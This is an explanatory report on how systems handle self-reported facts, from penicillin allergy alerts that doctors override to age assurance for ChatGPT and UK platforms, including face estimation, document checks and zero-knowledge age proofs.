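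A food assistant could use a similar list to ask users what happened when they last ate the food. "My throat closed" and "I felt bloated" call for different levels of caution, even if both users say "allergy". The assistant shouldn't use the answer to tell anyone to start eating nuts, because a mild reaction in the past doesn't guarantee a mild one next time. It also shouldn't rely on an old profile that lists no allergies, because 48% of the adults with a convincing allergy had developed at least one in adulthood.

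### Alerts that doctors click away

Hospital software already checks prescriptions against the allergy record, but doctors override most of its alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts they received in 2023.

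Many of the alerts were unnecessary. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the allergy record, while the rest concerned a related one. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug since the allergy was recorded, but the software evidently issued an alert anyway.

Doctors may stop distinguishing serious alerts from minor ones. When the record listed a potentially life-threatening reaction, such as anaphylaxis, prescribers still overrode 98.5% of about 8,100 alerts. For penicillins the override rate was 98.7%.

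These figures don't show how many patients came to harm. A doctor may override an alert because the old reaction was doubtful, or because the patient needs the drug and staff will monitor them. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of drug-allergy overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides raised the risk of harm from a drug sixfold.

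Doctors rarely learn from experience to be more careful about overriding allergy alerts. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* reports 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at one institution, or about one in 5,400. The rate must be higher among patients with a true allergy, but most doctors can override alerts for years without seeing a severe reaction. False records thus endanger patients who really are allergic, because doctors learn to disregard the alerts.

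Masud and colleagues suggest that a hospital could suppress 52 to 70% of the alerts without harm, assuming the patient has tolerated the drug. The upper figure is too high because it includes patients who received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. A later dose shows tolerance only if the patient had no reaction to it, which the study didn't check. A language model could search the patient's notes for a reaction before the software silences the alert.

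### When a doubtful report is worth believing

Believing a false allergy record usually does less harm than ignoring a true one, so a doctor can be right to follow a record that is probably wrong. If 5% of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy are actually allergic, a doctor who has to decide immediately should withhold penicillin if giving it to an allergic patient would be more than 19 times as harmful as using the second-choice antibiotic unnecessarily.

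That calculation covers a single course of treatment, but the allergy record affects every later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each course of a second-choice antibiotic does 1 unit of harm to a non-allergic patient. A supervised test counts as 2 units for the time and money it takes, and a reaction during the test adds another 5, because staff treat it at once. A reaction at home counts as 100 or 1,000 units. The table assumes that one dose settles whether a patient is allergic.

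| Policy for 1,000 patients, 50 of them allergic | Loss if a reaction at home costs 100 | Loss if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold penicillin | 950 per course | 950 per course |
| Give penicillin without a test | 5,000 once | 50,000 once |
| Test under supervision | 2,250 once | 2,250 once |

Withholding penicillin is best for patients who will need only one or two courses of antibiotics in their lives. Testing for the allergy is better for patients who will need three or more, no matter how bad a reaction at home would be, as long as the staff can control a reaction in the clinic.

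For patients with a PEN-FAST score of 0, the choice depends more on how severe a reaction would be. If 1% of them are allergic and a reaction at home counts as a loss of 100 units, giving 1,000 of them penicillin without a test leads to a total loss of 1,000 units, compared with 2,050 for testing. If a reaction counts as 1,000 units, the loss without testing is 10,000, and testing is again far better.

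For a patient with an old, vague penicillin record and an urgent infection, a useful prescribing system would recommend avoiding penicillin today if a good alternative exists, and booking a supervised dose once the patient has recovered. A system that can only approve or flag a drug cannot give this advice.

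## Age: declared, inferred and verified

Nearly everyone knows their own age, so a false age is seldom an honest mistake, unlike most false reports of penicillin allergy. Some users lie about their age to get something they want. Even a true age helps only if the system uses it, and chatbots don't reliably do so.

### Meal plans for 15-year-olds

In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots for three-day meal plans for four fictional 15-year-olds: a boy and a girl who were overweight, and a boy and a girl with obesity. The prompts gave each profile's age, sex, height and weight in words a teenager would use. A dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a one-day menu for each profile as the reference.

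On average, the chatbots' plans contained 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's. About two thirds of the gap came from carbohydrate, which was 115 g lower in the chatbots' plans. Carbohydrate supplied 32 to 36% of the energy in the chatbots' plans and 44 to 46% in the dietitian's. The guideline range for this age starts at 45%.

Part of the gap probably comes from the request. The example prompt asks for a "weight loss nutrition plan", but the dietitian followed guidance for teenagers, who are still growing. The dietitian cut about 500 kcal a day for the two teenagers with obesity and nothing for the two who were overweight but not obese, because the guidance aims to hold their weight steady or slow its rise. A chatbot that did what an overweight teenager asked would therefore recommend fewer calories than the dietitian did. A good adviser would have noticed the teenager's age and questioned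 the goal.

The study can't show whether the chatbots ignored the age, because Bilen and colleagues didn't request plans for adults of the same height and weight, and the chatbots may set energy too low for everyone. A tester could check this the way Hou and colleagues did for prescriptions, by changing only "15" to "35" and seeing whether the plan changes as much as a dietitian's would. Also, a single dietitian produced the reference, and the models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest.

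A plan that is 700 kcal too low could badly hurt a teenager who already controls their weight in unhealthy ways. Bilen and colleagues cite a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19, of whom 31.4% had looked for advice on healthy eating online, including from ChatGPT, and 10.5% had asked a family doctor. In the same survey, 10.5%, possibly including some of the same students, reported unhealthy ways of controlling their weight, such as vomiting after meals.

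### Nuts for a toddler

For small children, a parent reports the age. The parent knows it to the month and has no reason to lie, but may not know that it affects which foods are safe. Whole nuts such as macadamias can choke a small child, and the NHS advises against giving them to children under five. If a father asks for a trail mix recipe for a family walk and mentions that his 20-month-old is coming, the chatbot has to raise the choking risk because he hasn't asked about it.

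Researchers test this ability with SAGE-Eval, a set of prompts built on 104 safety facts from health and safety authorities. Each prompt is only loosely related to the fact the answer should mention. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models have often learned the relevant fact but don't mention it.

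The researchers tried to correct this failure by training with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy has the safety fact in its instructions, and the student copy doesn't. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each word by how likely it would be to write that word itself. Training then shifts the student towards words the teacher scores highly, so that it learns to use the fact without having it in its instructions. Training and test prompts covered different areas of safety, so the student couldn't pass by memorising the rules. According to the paper's abstract, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers in two of three fairly small models and matched it in the third.

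The scoring is well suited to a worried parent. Han and colleagues first compute how often a model gives the warning across all the prompts about one fact. Then they ask what share of facts reach a given pass rate:

S(τ) = share of safety facts for which the model warns in at least a fraction τ of the prompts

A model that warns about nuts in eight of ten wordings passes at τ = 0.8 but not at τ = 0.9. If the father uses one of the other two wordings, he gets no warning. These scores combine all kinds of safety facts, though, so they don't measure how well models apply rules about age.

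A child's age also goes out of date in a way that an allergy doesn't. An assistant that remembers "20 months old" will still advise against whole nuts when the child is ten, unless somebody corrects it. Storing the date of birth solves this, but a false date makes the calculated age wrong by the same number of years for as long as the account exists.

### Children with adult accounts

Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, gives the example of an eight-year-old who claims to be 13 because that is the platform's minimum age. Five years later he is 13, but his profile says 18, and the platform may show him adult content even though he never claimed to be an adult.

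Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) estimated that 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile, and 23% of those aged 8 to 12, had a "user age" of 18 or over. The research company Yonder surveyed 1,039 young users of six platforms. Some of the younger ones may have said YouTube when they meant YouTube Kids, which allows them a profile, and this will have affected the averages.

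Up to two thirds of the 8 to 12-year-olds with a profile had help from a parent or guardian in setting one up. A parent's report of a child's age is therefore no safeguard when the parent wants the child to have the account. In interviews for a related study, some parents called the minimum ages arbitrary and cared more about their child's maturity. They have a point, since age is a proxy for maturity here, as it is for the ability to chew in the rule about nuts. But a parent who gives a false date of birth to get around the minimum age also changes what the platform shows the child five years later.

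A later Ofcom survey seems to show an improvement. BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'*, published in late 2024, reports that 22% of 8 to 17-year-olds "lie that they are 18 or over on social media apps". If both surveys used the same question and sampled the same kind of children, the fall from 32% is too large to be due to chance.

The BBC's wording doesn't make clear whether the 22% is comparable with the 2022 figure. The 2022 figure is a share of children with their own profile, who made up 77% of young social media users. If the 22% is a share of all young users, it corresponds to about 29% of those with a profile, and most of the improvement disappears. The comparison also depends on whether the survey counted only children who had claimed to be adults, or also children like the eight-year-old, whose false age had since risen to 18 or over.

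The series won't resolve this, because Ofcom cancelled the release of *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*. According to the official notice, the method is no longer feasible now that the regulator's child protection codes are in force. A likely reason is that a date of birth no longer determines how a platform treats a user if the platform also estimates or checks ages.

### Why a teenager gains from a false age

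Someone with a nut allergy wants to know whether the curry is safe for him, so privacy is his only reason not to report the allergy truthfully. A teenager who wants to watch a restricted video wants it judged suitable for him whether or not it is, like the transplant patient who would rather have his risk overestimated.

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules whose subjects know something about the rule and adjust what they report or do to get the result they want. If f is the rule, a the person's true attribute and r what he reports, he chooses the r that maximises

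v(f(r)) − c(a, r)

Here v is how much he values the verdict, and c is how burdensome it is for someone with attribute a to report r. The designer has to choose f knowing that people will respond to it this way.

When a website only asks for a date of birth, c is close to zero for everybody. Suppose that access is worth 5 units (an invented number) to both an adult and a 15-year-old. Both will report being over 18, so the answer is almost useless for telling them apart. A user who says he is 15 is believable because he gives up access by saying so. It therefore makes sense to accept "I'm under 18" without proof and to doubt "I'm over 18".

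Now suppose the website introduces a check that places a burden of 1 unit on an adult, in time and lost privacy, and would take a 15-year-old 8 units to pass. The adult completes it and the teenager gives up. A stricter check, with a burden of 6 units for the adult and 20 for the teenager, also keeps the teenager out, but the adult leaves too. A good check is therefore much more burdensome for teenagers than for adults, and increasing the burden on everyone does not improve it.

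A false age affects judgments that a teenager wasn't thinking about when he gave it. If he claims to be 18 to get unrestricted stories from a chatbot, he also gets the answer meant for an adult when he asks about fasting. He might gladly have given his real age for that question, but the account uses the same age for every question.

### How ChatGPT guesses

*Age assurance* is any method of establishing a user's age, including asking them. A company that doesn't trust the answer can infer the user's age from their behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the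 user talks about.

If the model predicts that a user is a minor, ChatGPT applies extra protections, for example against violent or sexual role play, dangerous viral challenges and content promoting unhealthy dieting. OpenAI says it also defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. A prediction can change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may be switched to the one for teenagers.

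OpenAI predicts a user's age from his habits. He can appeal the prediction through Persona, an outside company, by sending a live selfie, an identity document or in some cases both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once he has verified his age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

The model sometimes takes minors for adults, which is a missed hazard, and adults for minors, which is a false alarm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the system at times took about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million minors. The 12% figure is second-hand, and OpenAI may have improved the model since.

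There is no comparable rate for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, whom ChatGPT had put in its teenage version. One said he would rather delete his account than send a selfie.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the model misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (the 5% is an invented figure). It then catches 88 minors, misses 12 and flags 45 adults, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. OpenAI could miss fewer minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but more adults would then have to send a selfie. The best argument for inference is that checking every adult would mean collecting 900 selfies from adults instead of 45.

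A recent test casts doubt on how well the system detects minors who reveal their age. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned middle school, puberty and homework, and some prompts said outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

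A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on long-term habits, and a few test accounts can't establish an error rate. But the system doesn't need long-term habits to interpret "I'm 13", which by the logic of strategic classification is the most believable thing a user can say about his age. The model writing the replies evidently had this information, but the system choosing the protections didn't act on it. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk", though this rating also reflects other failures, such as missing alerts to parents. The product did refuse explicit sexual role play, as promised.

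If mentioning school can move an account into the teenage version, a 15-year-old who wants to stay in the adult version has a reason to hide his age when he asks about a diet or a painkiller. OpenAI could reduce this problem by using an age given in a health question only to adjust that answer. But it would then knowingly leave a minor in the adult version, which regulators and parents would be unlikely to accept.

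### A regulator's doubts about inference

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) examines 32 pornography, social media and dating services, mostly during the first six months of new British child protection duties. Four of the social media services ask users for their age and then infer from their activity whether they are adults. ChatGPT, which the report doesn't assess, uses the same general method.

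Ofcom asked each of the four services how many users it was treating as children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they had failed to detect a large share of their young users. The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates include people who weren't logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. Ofcom still says the results reinforce its "long-standing, serious doubts" about some inference models.

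Even an accurate model needs data from a child's use of the service over some time before it can infer the child's age, and the child may see harmful content in the meantime. Ofcom therefore expects services to protect everyone they haven't yet determined to be an adult, including users who say that they are over 18. This protects children during that period, but new adult users also start out in the children's version.

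Most services that use inference defend it on privacy grounds. They say that demanding documents would mean collecting personal data from young users on a large scale, while the behavioural data already exist. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts inference as a way to find children under 13 who have got past a robust age check, but not as a way to make up for a weak or missing check. Ofcom wants services to replace inference or add another method, unless they can prove that it is highly effective.

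Children's accounts suggest that little has changed on social media so far. In late 2025, 73% of 11 to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties began. These figures are weak evidence about how well age inference works, because children also see such content when a service has their correct age but its moderators or recommendation system fail.

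### Estimating age from a face

Face estimation uses a model trained on pictures of people whose ages are known. It doesn't need to identify the person, and it works for adults who have no passport. Of the 32 services that Ofcom examined, 91% offered it, and it accounted for 68% of the checks that users completed on the pornography sites. Age checks of all kinds typically cost the services about 6 pence each.

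The difficulty is that a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old look alike. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation σ. The chance that someone of age a passes a threshold T is then

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − a) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses σ = 3 years, which is an invented figure and not a measurement of any product.

| True age | Passes with a threshold of 18 | Passes with a threshold of 25 |
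|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | less than 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 5% |
| 30 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

The right-hand column shows what Ofcom calls a challenge age. Shops do the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The challenge age lets almost no minors through, but 95% of the 20-year-olds in this example would have to prove their age another way, usually with a document. The privacy advantage of face estimation therefore goes mainly to people well over 18.

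Many services used face estimation without a challenge age, including several dating services and four of the five social media services that check users before showing adult content. In December 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps, the same share as before the duties began. The December sample had only 118 people, so the true share could be about 6 points higher or lower. A visit doesn't prove that someone passed the check, but average times of one to four hours on an app suggest that some did. The dating services have since begun to add challenge ages.

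Ofcom also gives the share of users whom each method judged to be adults: 58% for face estimation, 73% for matching a photo with an identity document and 96% for open banking, where a bank confirms the age. These figures don't show error rates, because different people choose different methods and nobody recorded their true ages. A low figure could mean that a method is good at turning away children or bad at recognising adults. To measure accuracy, testers need people of known age. They should report results separately for 16 and 17-year-olds, because a good average can hide frequent mistakes just below the threshold. The results should also cover different demographic groups, since some services had to retrain their models after finding disparities.

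### Documents and what a breach exposes

A passport gives an exact date of birth, so a 17-year-old is no harder to judge than a ten-year-old. The service or its contractor compares the photo on the document with a selfie. This method can still match faces wrongly, and it excludes adults who have no suitable document. Its main drawback is that it gives a website the user's name, face and document number when the website needs only a yes or no.

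Many users want to keep the link between their name and the website private, though their age alone is hardly sensitive. Ofcom reports that among former users of online pornography who said they wouldn't return because of concerns about proving their age, 76% didn't want to share personal information with such sites and 71% distrusted the companies that check ages.

Their fears have some basis. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach involving its customer service contractor, 5CA, that may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. 5CA used the photos to review appeals about age. Some of those users were presumably adults whom an earlier check had mistaken for minors, so that check's errors had helped create the store of documents.

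How long a company keeps documents determines how many a single breach can expose. A company that checks 1,000 documents a day holds about 42 at any time if it deletes each one after an hour, 7,000 if it deletes them after a week and 30,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. In Ofcom's report, a contractor for one pornography service keeps faces and documents for up to an hour. One social media service generally keeps data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days, and another shortened its period from seven days to three. Deletion limits the damage from a sudden theft, but someone who has secret access for months can copy each document as it arrives.

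Two of the social media services process personal data, including face images, only on the user's device, so they don't keep a store of it. The service receives a pass or fail, along with the time and method of the check. Several pornography services also receive only a pass or fail, but from a contractor that sees the data. Processing on the device protects the data better, although the user still has to trust the software.

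Age checks seem to deter young children where a website uses them. In an Ofcom study that tracked the devices of 8 to 14-year-olds, 8% visited a pornography site within a month, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Five children visited such sites both before and after the duties began, and their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in between, fell from 122 to 8. Five children are far too few to estimate an effect. Of the pornography sites visited, 47% had no checks.

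Some adults also stayed away. Estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third after the checks began. The data don't separate children from adults, and they miss some visits, but in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began. Some of them may have decided that access wasn't worth going through a check.

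### Proving an age without showing it

A cryptographic proof of age is meant to be as accurate as an identity document without requiring the user to hand one over. An issuer that already knows the user's date of birth, such as a government office or a bank, signs a digital statement containing it and stores the statement on the user's phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone computes a proof that the signed date is at least 18 years ago, and the website checks the proof against the issuer's public key. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals only that this claim is true, without disclosing the date of birth.

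In a well-designed system, the issuer also doesn't learn which websites the user visits, and two websites can't tell from their proofs that they are dealing with the same person. If the issuer were a bank that could see these visits, it could compile a list of its customers' visits to adult sites, which would be worse for them than showing a document to one site.

In strategic classification terms, such a proof makes the check easy for adults to pass while keeping it hard for teenagers. It can also end the conflict between privacy and repeated checks, because one signed statement works for any number of websites. However, the proof is only as accurate as the issuer's records, and adults without a bank account or an official document may be unable to get one. It also shows only that the statement belongs to an adult, and someone else may be using it on a shared family tablet. Tying the statement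 to the owner's fingerprint or face on the device helps, but makes the system harder to set up.

Few users choose age checks that take effort to set up. Of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample, 12 accepted digital identity services, some of which let users prove their age once and reuse the result. These identity services don't necessarily use zero-knowledge proofs, but they take about as much effort to set up as those that do. They accounted for only 2% of completed checks, and one provider dropped them after a week because users gave up partway through. A selfie takes seconds, and most people visiting one website won't spend ten minutes setting up a credential that saves them time only after they have used it on several sites. Uptake would probably rise if the credential were already on their phones, for example because the government had issued it with their driving licence.
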